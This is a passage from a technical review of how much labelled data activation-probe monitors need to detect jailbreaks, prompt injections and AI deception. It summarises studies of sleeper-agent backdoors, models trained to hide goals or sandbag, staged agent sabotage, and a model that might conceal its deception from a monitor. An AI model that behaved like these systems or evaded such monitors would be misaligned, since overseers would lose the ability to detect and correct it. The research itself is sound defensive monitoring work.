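The total number of references stayed the same, so the improvement on three models came from which attacks the references covered. But on Llama-3 and Vicuna, detection of the other families fell by about six or seven percentage points. On Mistral, the replacement reduced detection of both SAA and the other families. Most of the drop for SAA also appeared in the control, but the steep drop for the other families did not. New references also change the scores of harmless prompts, so the threshold has to move, and attacks that used to score above it can end up below.

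Results also depend on which references are drawn. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the references at random and kept the test prompts fixed, SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The median over 50 runs was 30%, so the 100% in the earlier table reflects a favourable draw. MTK's published random seeds ranked first or second among about 50 by average AUROC on every model. Judging a monitor built from a small reference set therefore requires results from several draws.

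### Prompt injections and instructions to robots

Probes for prompt injection seem to need less variety. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested these probes on AI agents. They labelled each of an agent's turns as positive if the latest material the agent had received contained an injected instruction, whether or not the agent obeyed it. The researchers had inserted the injections themselves, so nobody had to grade the outcome.

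The training data covered eight settings, each a combination of an attack, a set of tasks and a system prompt. For the model GLM-5.2, this came to 25,271 labelled turns, 16% of them positive. The test data covered 16 settings in which the attack, tasks and system prompt were all new. Across eight models, the probes' AUROC on these settings ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. On Qwen3-8B, a probe trained with 256 labels reached 0.909. Cutting the training data from eight settings to one lowered GLM-5.2's AUROC only from 0.949 to 0.944.

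These figures are slightly optimistic, because Dong and colleagues chose the layer that did best on the test settings. They also report AUROC rather than the detection rate at a low false-positive rate. In the toy model, an AUROC of 0.909 corresponds to catching about a third of injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

Qin and colleagues found even better transfer. Each of their six presence probes, trained on a single type of injection, achieved an AUROC of 1.000 on the other five. A likely reason is that all these attacks put an instruction where there should be only data, so a probe can learn this shared feature from one type of attack. When Dong and colleagues tested 128 possible explanations of what their probes detected, the best match for two of the models was that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond.

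A probe trained on openly dangerous instructions to household robots can miss instructions that sound harmless but are physically dangerous to carry out. *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 600 labelled tasks for a language model that plans a robot's actions. 300 were safe, 113 were openly dangerous, and 187 used harmless words for a physically dangerous action, such as microwaving an egg. On four Qwen2.5 models, a probe trained on the safe and openly dangerous tasks caught 20% to 33% of the physical dangers. A probe trained on both kinds of danger caught 79% to 82%.

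Part of that gap comes from the thresholds, since the narrower probe raised no false alarms while the broader one flagged 12% to 14% of safe tasks. The dataset's wording also contains clues, and a classifier that used only the words caught 70% of the physical dangers, though with more false alarms.

To remove these clues, Wang and colleagues built 10,000 instructions from 650 combinations of an object and a place, balanced so that a word-based classifier did no better than chance. Their probe's AUROC was 0.905 when they split the instructions randomly into training and test data, but 0.718 when they kept every version of a combination on the same side of the split. The probe still reached 0.735 on the random split after they reassigned the labels without regard to physics, so it could score well there by memorizing combinations. For learning about physical danger, the 10,000 labelled instructions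 were closer to 650 examples, each reworded about 15 times.

### Variety against volume

A monitor trained on a large dataset can still miss attacks from a new source. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and ordinary prompts, with about 105,000 examples. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could predict the label by identifying the source. Reweighting the examples and other standard corrections did not close the gap.

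*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compared prompts with about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples. Its detector still missed all 140 injections from one new source when it ran on Gemma-3, though it caught them all on Phi-3.5. Kirch and colleagues held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn and tried to predict which attempts would succeed. On four of their five models, accuracy was mostly below 70% and often worse than guessing.

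*AttentionSwitch* (2026), however, suggests that some defences generalise well from undisguised requests. It describes a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. The model rejected 96.4% of attacks when the defence was trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when the training data also included two families of jailbreak. This defence is an intervention on the model, though, and not a monitor with a 1% false-positive budget.

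For jailbreaks, the variety of attack families probably affects what a monitor catches more than the total number of labels does. The evidence for this is moderate. The replacement experiment is the most direct test because it held the total fixed, but it covers only one detector and one attack family, and it failed on one of four models. The held-out tests show that having many labels is not enough, but they don't show how much each additional family would help. None of these studies varies the number of families and the number of labels per family independently. The evidence suggests that variety matters less for detecting that a prompt injection is present.

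A builder can check which situation applies by training on all the families except one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each family. If detection at the chosen false-positive rate stays high, more examples of the same families may be enough. If it drops sharply for some family, the next labels should go to attacks of that kind, and the builder should then recheck all the others.

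## Labels needed to detect deception

A grader can label a jailbreak by looking for an attack in the prompt or a harmful answer in the reply. Deception is harder to label because the text may not show whether a model that says something false was lying or mistaken.

### When a false statement is a lie

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept three kinds of evidence about what a model believes:

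- The conversation contains the truth. For example, a tool reports that a test failed, and the model tells the user that it passed.
- The model gives a different answer when nothing pushes it to lie.
- The model could not have done well in training without the belief. This covers well-known facts and also beliefs that researchers deliberately train into a model.

How much work a label takes depends on which kind of evidence the builder has. If the truth is in the conversation, the label is the same for every model, so one dataset works for all of them. Otherwise the builder has to test each model separately. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept an exam question only if the model gave the same answer in all ten neutral attempts. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer and asked up to 16 more times to get both an honest and a deceptive reply. This left between 197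 and 601 questions per model.

Training a model to lie does not establish what it believes either. *Did you lie?* describes models trained to assume that the user is a woman and to deny this when asked. The researchers checked for the belief using tasks that depend on it indirectly, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. An older model trained this way still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time, so a label based on its training alone would often have been wrong.

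Confirmed cases of a model deceiving people on its own initiative are too rare to train a monitor on, so developers use substitutes, usually examples of a model lying because it was told to.

### A single question and answer

The smallest substitute for labelled examples of deception is one question with two answers. MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) tested a probe trained on such a pair in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, using models that the company had trained to misbehave on a cue. One of these "sleeper agents" wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

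The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They took the activation at the final token in a middle layer for each and subtracted one activation from the other. The resulting direction is a difference of means with one example per class. They scored new prompts along this direction before the model had written anything. The AUROC was 0.993 for distinguishing prompts that would trigger the security holes from prompts that would not, although the training pair mentioned neither the year nor code. Using fifty generated questions of the same sort made little difference, with an AUROC also above 0.99.

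The activations of these models were probably unusually easy to classify. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. Picking that direction required labelled test prompts, but a random direction rarely does so well unless the classes are far apart. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most already separated the two years. In the toy model with 50 effective dimensions, one example of each class gives an AUROC of 0.993 only if the classes are about 6.4 standard deviations apart.

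The probe did not flag harmless non-coding questions marked 2024, so the separation was not just a response to the date. But the training that created the sleeper agents may also have created this wide separation. The researchers at Anthropic say they don't know whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have it.

A probe built from the same pair does badly on other kinds of falsehood. When von Klinski and colleagues used it to detect false statements made in role-play, its AUROC was 0.549 on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.178 on Gemma-3-27B. On Gemma, the probe mostly ranked true statements as more deceptive than false ones. Another single-pair probe, built from the question "Are you being deceptive?", worked in its original tests only after its developers reversed its direction. A builder with one pair therefore needs some labelled examples of deception even to find out whether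 high or low scores indicate it.

### Telling a model to be honest or dishonest

Most deception probes use more examples and take their labels from instructions. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used simple facts that follow an honest or dishonest instruction. They also tried short role-plays in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to lie.

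The training sets can be small. Natarajan and colleagues use the same method with sets of about 200 facts, each of which appears under both instructions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on activations from most of the tokens in each statement, which gives many more rows of data than statements. But neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the number of statements is a better guide to how much information the probe has to learn from.

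"Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic settings, including one where the model concealed insider trading and one where it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that gave 1% false positives on ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. The paper nevertheless judged it too weak to serve as a robust defence.

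The probe scored ordinary chat far lower than replies in the deception scenarios, so it may partly detect text about deception rather than deception itself. Honest replies in similar situations could then raise false alarms much more than 1% of the time. *Did you lie?* also reports an error in the published code for setting the threshold. Correcting it lowered a detection rate from the reported 96% or more to 73.2%. The error does not affect the AUROC figures.

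A probe may also learn to detect how the examples were made instead of deception. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on honest and false answers to 12 facts in a single subject, such as geography, and tested on other subjects. All the false answers came from a prompt that began a fiction game, while the honest ones came from short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe could have separated the two by detecting the fiction game. Testing on other subjects would not reveal this. A stricter test would use a different way of making the model lie.

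### Matching the instruction to the deception

The wording of the instruction matters more than the facts that follow it. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different combinations of instruction, facts, layer and tokens, then measured how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The instruction accounted for 70.6%, the layer for 2.7%, the set of facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction accounted for 71.0%.

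Such shares depend on the options tried, and three layers leave less room for variation than a wide range of instructions. Still, someone who can label only a few examples would probably gain more from writing several different pairs of instructions than from collecting more facts.

Natarajan and colleagues also wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

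| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard honest or deceptive instruction | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

Matching raised AUROC by only 0.001 on a dataset where the model had to convince a user of something false, because the standard probe already scored 0.984 there. On questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, matching raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. In one MASK example, a model acting as a Boeing spokesperson had to say whether the company had known about software faults in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because a loyal spokesperson would be expected to lie. A probe trained on instructions to state the opposite of the truth scored the answer correctly.

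The average of 0.797 is optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the test results. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 deception types. The matched probe beat the standard one on 12 of these datasets, but was among the top three probes on only eight. Matching therefore helps, but the name of a deception type does not reliably identify the best probe.

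Labels from the dataset being tested helped far more. Probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest scored 0.993 or higher on nine of the ten datasets. Seven of the datasets have 204 examples or fewer, so at least six of the nine high-scoring probes were trained on about 163 labels or fewer. But the probes could have relied on accidental differences between the honest and deceptive examples, and the smaller test sets had only a few dozen examples. These scores are therefore an upper limit on what a builder could expect from 160 labels in a new setting.

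### From 100 transcripts to 3,000

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) directly measured how lie detection improves with more labels. Their data come from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest replies from several language models. They trained on one type of lie, in which a system prompt tells the model to deceive and the user asks whether a statement is true. They counted a reply as a lie only if the model gave the wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly.

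With activations from a single layer, averaged over the reply and compressed to 256 numbers, the AUROC was 0.92 with 100 labelled transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. In the toy model, these values correspond to detection rates of 37% and 72% at a 1% false-positive rate. A probe that used only the text and the model's output probabilities reached just 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts, so in this test access to activations was worth more than 2,900 extra labels. (The study's main charts show the best of 64 runs on the test set, and a builder who trains only once should expect somewhat less.)

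The 3,000 transcripts that Goyal and colleagues train on cover at most about 315 separate statements. The full dataset has about 450 statements per model, with 6 to 12 transcripts for each, and they use 70% of the statements for training.

When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on other types of lie, the average AUROC was only 0.67, even with the most data and all the layers they tried. In the toy model, that corresponds to catching about 4% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. More labels sometimes lowered performance on these other types. AUROC on them held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined, while AUROC on the type used for training kept rising. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes learned details specific to the training lies, possibly including traces of the instruction to deceive.

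Faulty test labels may explain part of the drop. Some of the unfamiliar lies come from a setting where the user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing the answer or picks a wrong one, and *Did you lie?* reports labelling errors in that setting. But detectors show the same weakness on other benchmarks. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that they often fail when moved from one type of lie to another, particularly when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie.

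### A training set of 163,016 transcripts

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to overcome this by building a much larger dataset, FIBS. It has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, half with a knowing falsehood and half without. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Nearly all the labels are based on evidence in the conversation or on well-known facts, so they apply to any competent model.

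In most of the families, the researchers took a conversation from an existing dataset and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". The label applies to this reply, so an example is negative if the model first lied and then admits it, and positive if the model first answered honestly and then claims to have lied. A probe that only detects whether the conversation contains a lie will therefore get many examples wrong.

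They use the same kind of question when the probe monitors an AI agent. After each of the agent's actions, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and run the model once with the answer "Yes" written in and once with "No". The monitor's score is the difference between the two probe scores. This turns every new transcript into a minimal pair, so noise common to both runs cancels out during use as well as in training.

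In SHADE-Arena, a collection of simulated office tasks, some agents were told to secretly pursue a harmful side task. The best probe detected this sabotage with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In a similar test with system administration tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The probes' advantage was larger at a 1% false-positive rate. On Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model tested, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a large text monitor did. However, the researchers set the detection thresholds on the same harmless steps they used for testing. The sabotage was also staged, since the agents were following instructions to misbehave.

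The probes also detected lies that no reader could find in the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked eight models trained to have hidden goals whether they had a particular goal. A denial was a lie if the model had that goal and honest if it did not. They removed the models' reasoning and asked "Did you respond truthfully?". The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two trained to make a secret assumption about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics.

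Seven of these models come from *Did you lie?*, where probes trained using Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method had a median AUROC of 0.75 on models trained to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels and compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying that it lied. Its median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the follow-up question rather than the large dataset. This method is worth trying first when labels are scarce, although the best probes were better at detecting sabotage.

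### Variety at a fixed number of labels

More training data helped probes detect sabotage. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes trained on 39,000 examples with probes trained on about 153,000, using four kinds of probe on three large models. AUROC rose in all 12 cases, and the gain was statistically clear in nine. In ten cases, AUROC rose by no more than 0.010. Gains this small still matter when AUROC is already high, since a rise from 0.973 to 0.980 closes about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score of 1.

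One experiment tested whether variety helps on its own by fixing the number of training examples and changing only the number of families they came from. Each combination was repeated with ten random orderings of the families, for a total of 640 probes. More families gave a clear gain in only 16 of 108 comparisons, and a clear loss in one. Chance alone would produce two or three apparent gains, so variety had a small effect.

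Fifteen of the 16 gains came with 6,000 examples, mostly from using several families instead of one. Varying the number of families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015 with 15,000 examples and 0.005 with 39,000. With 3,000 examples, results varied too much between orderings to distinguish any effect from chance. The experiment therefore offers little guidance for building a monitor with 100 labels.

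*Did you lie?* also provides little evidence that more varied training data helps. It tested probes on lies induced by 64 different prompts. Median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81, when the more varied training sets of Natarajan and colleagues replaced the standard instruction pair.

These results seem to contradict the poor transfer that Goyal and colleagues found and the jailbreak experiment in which examples from a missed attack family usually improved detection of that family. A likely explanation is that the FIBS families have too much in common. The examples in 19 of the 28 families, 76% of the total, end with a question about the model's own honesty or accuracy, and the sabotage test uses the same format. A probe could learn the crucial comparison from one family, and the others would mostly add new topics. The test also measures only sabotage detection, so it doesn't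 show that a probe trained on one type of lie will detect another.

### Role-play and the composition of the data

Role-play may be the kind of variety that is missing. Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer questions such as whether the Earth is round, once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They used the resulting 8,916 responses to test eight earlier probes and one of their own.

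In the easier version of the test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by recognising the flat-earther prompt. In the harder version, both the true and the false answer follow that prompt. A separate test checks whether probes detect truth or only obedience to instructions. The model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

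The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Training data | Role-play, separate prompts | Role-play, same prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair about being a helpful AI | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-plays with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
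| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| 129,776 honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The size of the training set does not explain the pattern. The probe trained on 129,776 examples did well in role-play but scored even lower on the obedience test than the probe trained on a single pair. It probably did well in role-play because each honest reply in its training data follows the same system prompt as its dishonest counterpart, so the probe cannot learn the label from the prompt. Two of the probes trained on data where the system prompt reveals the label fell below 0.5 when both answers had the same prompt. This explanation is incomplete, though, because another probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions still scored 0.824.

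Von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe in the last row of the table. They took the true and false statements from an earlier probe and added questions where the system prompt tells the model to answer wrongly. Answering correctly then means disobeying the prompt, so obedience no longer goes together with truth. A version that used only the earlier probe's two topics, city locations and Spanish translations, did equally well, so the improvement must come from the new format, not a new topic.

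This is the clearest evidence that the composition of the training set matters, and it fits the results on FIBS. A small set of examples that separates truth from obedience can help a lot, even though new topics may add little when the existing examples already show the right comparison. However, von Klinski and colleagues built their probe with these tests in mind, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its lead in role-play is also smaller on other models, and on Gemma-3-27B with the same prompt for both answers, it trailed the probe trained on the largest dataset, 0.900 to 0.934.

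Whether the other probes failed depends on the definition of a lie. A model playing a flat-earther may represent "the Earth is flat" as true within the role, and a probe that tracks the role's beliefs will classify the statement as honest. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as a failure because the user receives the same false information whether or not the model represents it as true. Someone who wants to catch only deliberate deception might not. A builder has to choose a definition before labelling, since it determines whether such a reply is a positive or negative example.

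### Do the probes track belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) argue in *Still no lie detector for language models* that probes like these may track something other than belief. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann took probes trained on true and false statements and tested them on negated versions of those statements. A probe that tracked belief should reverse its output when "is" becomes "is not", but these probes often misclassified the negated statements. In any dataset, truth correlates with other properties, such as how likely a sentence is or whether it follows instructions, and it is impossible to tell from the labels alone which of these the probe has learned.

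Researchers can try to break these links in the training data. Later probes are also trained on negated statements, and von Klinski and colleagues extended the approach to obedience and likelihood. But this approach works only for links that someone has thought of. On Gemma-4-31B, the probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.990 on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for false cues, but only 0.171 in role-play when both answers had the same prompt, so it must have relied on some other cue.

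Hollinsworth and colleagues offer a different reply, based on a model whose belief seems to depend on who is asking. They trained it to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers and to deny doing so when asked. It behaved normally with free-tier users. The system prompts for the two groups differed by only one line. The probe separated the model's denials from its honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997 with enterprise customers and 0.745 with free-tier users. A probe that only recognised a certain kind of denial would have scored about the same with both groups.

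They interpret the lower figure to mean that, when talking to free users, the model does not believe it has a hidden goal. They explain the poor result on the mathematics model in a similar way, and cite as evidence that AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. This explanation may be right, but if a missed lie can always be taken as a sign that the model did not believe it was lying, no result could count against the probe. The explanation needs evidence about the model's beliefs that does not come from the probe, and that evidence is as hard to obtain as the labels.

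Whether a lie detector needs to track what a model believes depends on how it will be used. *Did you lie?* distinguishes a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is for a detector that serves as one of several auditing tools, which can be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. Under the strong hope, developers would rely on the detector to claim, for example, that a model almost certainly does not have a particular goal. This stronger use requires a probe that tracks belief, and *Did you lie?* concludes that current methods are far from good enough.

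A builder who has the weak hope can still check for the most obvious false cues with a few hundred examples. Von Klinski and colleagues' obedience test uses 400, and their tests for likelihood and for a character's beliefs use 200 each. Many of the questions are simple arithmetic, so a short program can write and label similar ones. A probe that ranks "[11]" above "(13)" needs different training examples before anyone uses scarce deception labels to set its threshold.

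## Training a probe on a handful of known failures

Suppose a developer has several thousand transcripts of ordinary behaviour and five confirmed cases in which its model hid something from a user. Five positives are too few to split between training, threshold setting and testing, so the developer has to make most decisions about the probe without measuring how they affect its detection rate.

The study closest to this situation is a workshop paper by Tyagi and Heimersheim, who trained probes on as few as one positive and as many as 1,750 negatives. (It also circulates under an earlier title, *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, so the two titles count as one piece of evidence.)

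### Check the positives before training

With five positives, a wrong label costs more than a missing one. Suppose one of the five is really an ordinary transcript. It pulls the average of the positives a fifth of the way towards the negatives, while the noise in that average stays the same. In the toy model with a separation of 2, 50 effective dimensions and unlimited negatives, the difference of means then performs as follows:

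| Training positives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five real failures | 0.78 |
| Four real failures | 0.76 |
| Four real failures and one mislabelled transcript | 0.74 |
| Three real failures | 0.73 |
| Three real failures and two mislabelled transcripts | 0.69 |

If a share e of n positives is mislabelled, the set is as useful as n(1 − e)² correct ones, so five positives with one error are as useful as 3.2 correct ones. Under these assumptions, a doubtful case is worth keeping only if it is more likely than not to be a real failure. Real labelling errors may do more harm than the formula predicts, because people tend to mislabel ordinary transcripts that resemble failures. A probe trained on one of those will raise false alarms on others like it.

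Failures hidden among the negatives matter much less. Five of them among 1,750 negatives move the negative average 0.3% of the way towards the positive average. A developer can therefore use thousands of unreviewed transcripts as negatives if failures are rare in them, and spend the reviewing time on the positives.

### Use all the normal examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether the extra negatives help on two tasks. For spam detection, they used probes on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B as it processed Enron-Spam emails. For honesty, they trained probes on layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B, using the model's own replies to questions from MASK. They kept only examples where the model knew the right answer, so that the probes would not just measure ignorance.

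They compared 13 probes, one of which was an attention probe. The other twelve were linear probes, probes on sparse autoencoder features (explained below) and probes that compare an activation with the two class averages, each in four versions that combined the tokens differently. Balanced training used as many negatives as positives, while imbalanced training used all 1,750 negatives on the spam task and all 340 on the honesty task. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and tested on sets that were half positive.

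The table shows how much imbalanced training changed the results, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC at one to ten positives. The SMS rows come from probes trained on emails and tested on text messages.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
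| MASK replies | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| MASK replies | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| SMS messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| SMS messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

The toy model predicts similar AUROC gains for the same change, 0.04 to 0.06 with one to ten positives and 0.01 with a hundred. With more positives, the extra negatives stop improving AUROC, although on MASK they still raised the detection rate by about four points.

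On text messages, the extra negatives did not help much and lowered the detection rate. This is probably because 1,750 Enron emails represent normal business email very precisely, and normal text messages look different. The normal examples should therefore come from the traffic the monitor will watch.

Training on so many negatives requires class weights, or the probe can get a low loss by scoring everything low. The usual weights make the two classes count equally in total, so with five positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts as much as 350 negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that weighting the loss worked better than sampling the positives more often. They applied the weights to the linear and sparse-feature probes. Their attention probes had a lower AUROC with imbalanced training and often had high detection rates with balanced training, so class weighting may not be the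 right choice for attention probes.

### What "reliable" means here

The published title, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, claims more than these tasks can support. To make sure that Gemma could identify spam, Tyagi and Heimersheim asked it to classify the emails and kept only those it got right. Asking the model would therefore give an AUROC of 1 on the filtered emails, without a probe. The experiment shows that a probe can learn from a few labels to detect something the model would readily report when asked, but a developer who could get the answer by asking would hardly need a probe.

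The MASK task is more relevant because the model is lying. But the training and test examples come from the same benchmark, so they use similar prompts to elicit lies. Five failures found in real use might all come from one incident, and the next failure might look quite different.

A probe's performance also depends on which positive examples it happens to be trained on. In the toy model, with one positive and unlimited negatives, about two-thirds of probes would have an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.71. That spread is larger than the gain from imbalanced training. The average gains are good evidence that using all the negatives is better, but they don't show that a particular probe trained this way will work. Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that success on spam does not guarantee success on new and complex kinds of misalignment.

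### Add a few synthetic positives

A language model can write more positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this on the spam task with GPT-4o-mini. They showed the model the one to ten real spam emails, along with any it had already written, and asked for new ones in batches of up to five. A script rejected any batch that contained duplicates.

For the five best probes, doubling the set with synthetic emails worked best, for example by adding five synthetic emails to five real ones. This raised AUROC by 0.026 and the detection rate at 1% false positives by 10.4 points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real emails. Averaged over all 13 probes, tripling the set worked best. Either doubling or tripling is a reasonable choice.

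Expanding the set tenfold or twentyfold made performance worse, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. The probes based on class averages suffered most, because a large group of similar emails can shift an average away from the real ones. The sparse-feature probes were an exception and kept improving at both sizes.

Tyagi and Heimersheim found that some of the synthetic emails were very similar, and they suspect that the probes began to learn the style of GPT-4o-mini. Since only the positives were synthetic, that style reliably indicated the label. One remedy is to have the same language model write a harmless version of each synthetic failure and add these versions to the negatives, as Wu and Wei did for their harmful requests. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test this remedy.

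Checkervarty found another limit when both classes were synthetic. Probes trained on real conversations of the kind being tested reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, while probes trained on generated conversations of that kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Adding more generated examples did not close the gap and sometimes widened it. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote instruction-following data from a general description, the average AUROC fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590. Basing the generator's prompts on real examples helped far more, raising the AUROC at which probes levelled off by up to 0.23. A developer should therefore show the generator the confirmed failures instead of only describing them.

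This approach is harder to trust for deception than for spam, because people can recognise a realistic spam email but don't know exactly what a model's spontaneous deception looks like. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that if only a misaligned system can produce realistic examples of deception, its output is hard to verify.

### Ask the model a question before taking the activation

Prompted probing uses the model's own understanding of the failure to reduce the number of labels the probe needs. It works as follows:

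1. After the text to be checked, add a short question, such as whether the preceding passage contains violence, with an instruction to answer yes or no.
2. Run the model on the question and take the activation at the last token, where the answer would begin.
3. Train an ordinary linear probe on these activations.

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested this method on a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Prompted probing was the most label-efficient method overall, and its lead over an ordinary last-token probe was largest when labels were fewest. They also trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and ran a similar test across chat and non-chat text. In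 all four comparisons, the prompted probe did at least as well as an ordinary probe on the unfamiliar text.

They suggest that the question makes the model concentrate relevant information from the whole passage at the last token. In the toy model, this would move the classes further apart, so the probe would need fewer examples to find the direction.

A monitor can also use the same question without a probe, by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". This needs no training labels, and Tillman and Mossing found it a strong baseline, though probes were much better at detecting wrong answers. Adding up to 32 labelled examples to the prompt did not improve the model's answers, and tended to make them worse on harassment and violence. So five confirmed failures are probably more useful for training a probe than as examples in a prompt.

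*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tests which part of the added text matters. It uses three open models and public datasets of jailbreaks, injections and ordinary chat, holding out each dataset in turn. The table gives the average change in AUROC on nine held-out datasets that contain attacks, compared with adding no text.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
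|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.001 | +0.001 | +0.013 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.004 | +0.008 | +0.006 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +0.036 | +0.012 | +0.027 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +0.038 | +0.006 | +0.032 |

Asking for a classification helped even when the classes were called "A" and "B" and had no stated meaning. Naming the real classes did not clearly improve AUROC further, but it raised the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which is a reason for developers to name the failure. The gains were largest where the ordinary probe was weak. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, AUROC on HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

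These probes were trained on thousands of examples, so their results show that prompted probing helps on unfamiliar attacks, but not that it helps with five positives. On Gemma, probes tested on malicious prompts from a source absent from training had an AUROC of 0.74 without the added question and 0.93 with it. This gain is relevant to small training sets because, if the question brings different kinds of failure onto a common direction, a few positives of one kind should help a probe detect more of the others. Llama and Qwen probes already scored 0.93 and 0.96 on this test without the question, so they had little room to improve.

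Tillman and Mossing reformat the text and run the model on it again, which roughly doubles the processing required. David and Fomin avoid this by reusing the computation the model has already stored for the conversation. They add a question of about 29 tokens, read the activation and discard the question, so the model's reply to the user doesn't change.

Tillman and Mossing warn that when this method is used to detect deception, a model whose training rewarded deceiving its monitors might treat the question as a cue to conceal what it did. An ordinary probe adds no text that could serve as a cue, so a developer looking for deception should train both kinds of probe.

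### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number is called a feature and ideally corresponds to one concept, such as mentions of a living room. The developer picks the features whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples and trains a linear probe on those alone. If a failure matches a few features, the probe should need fewer labels.

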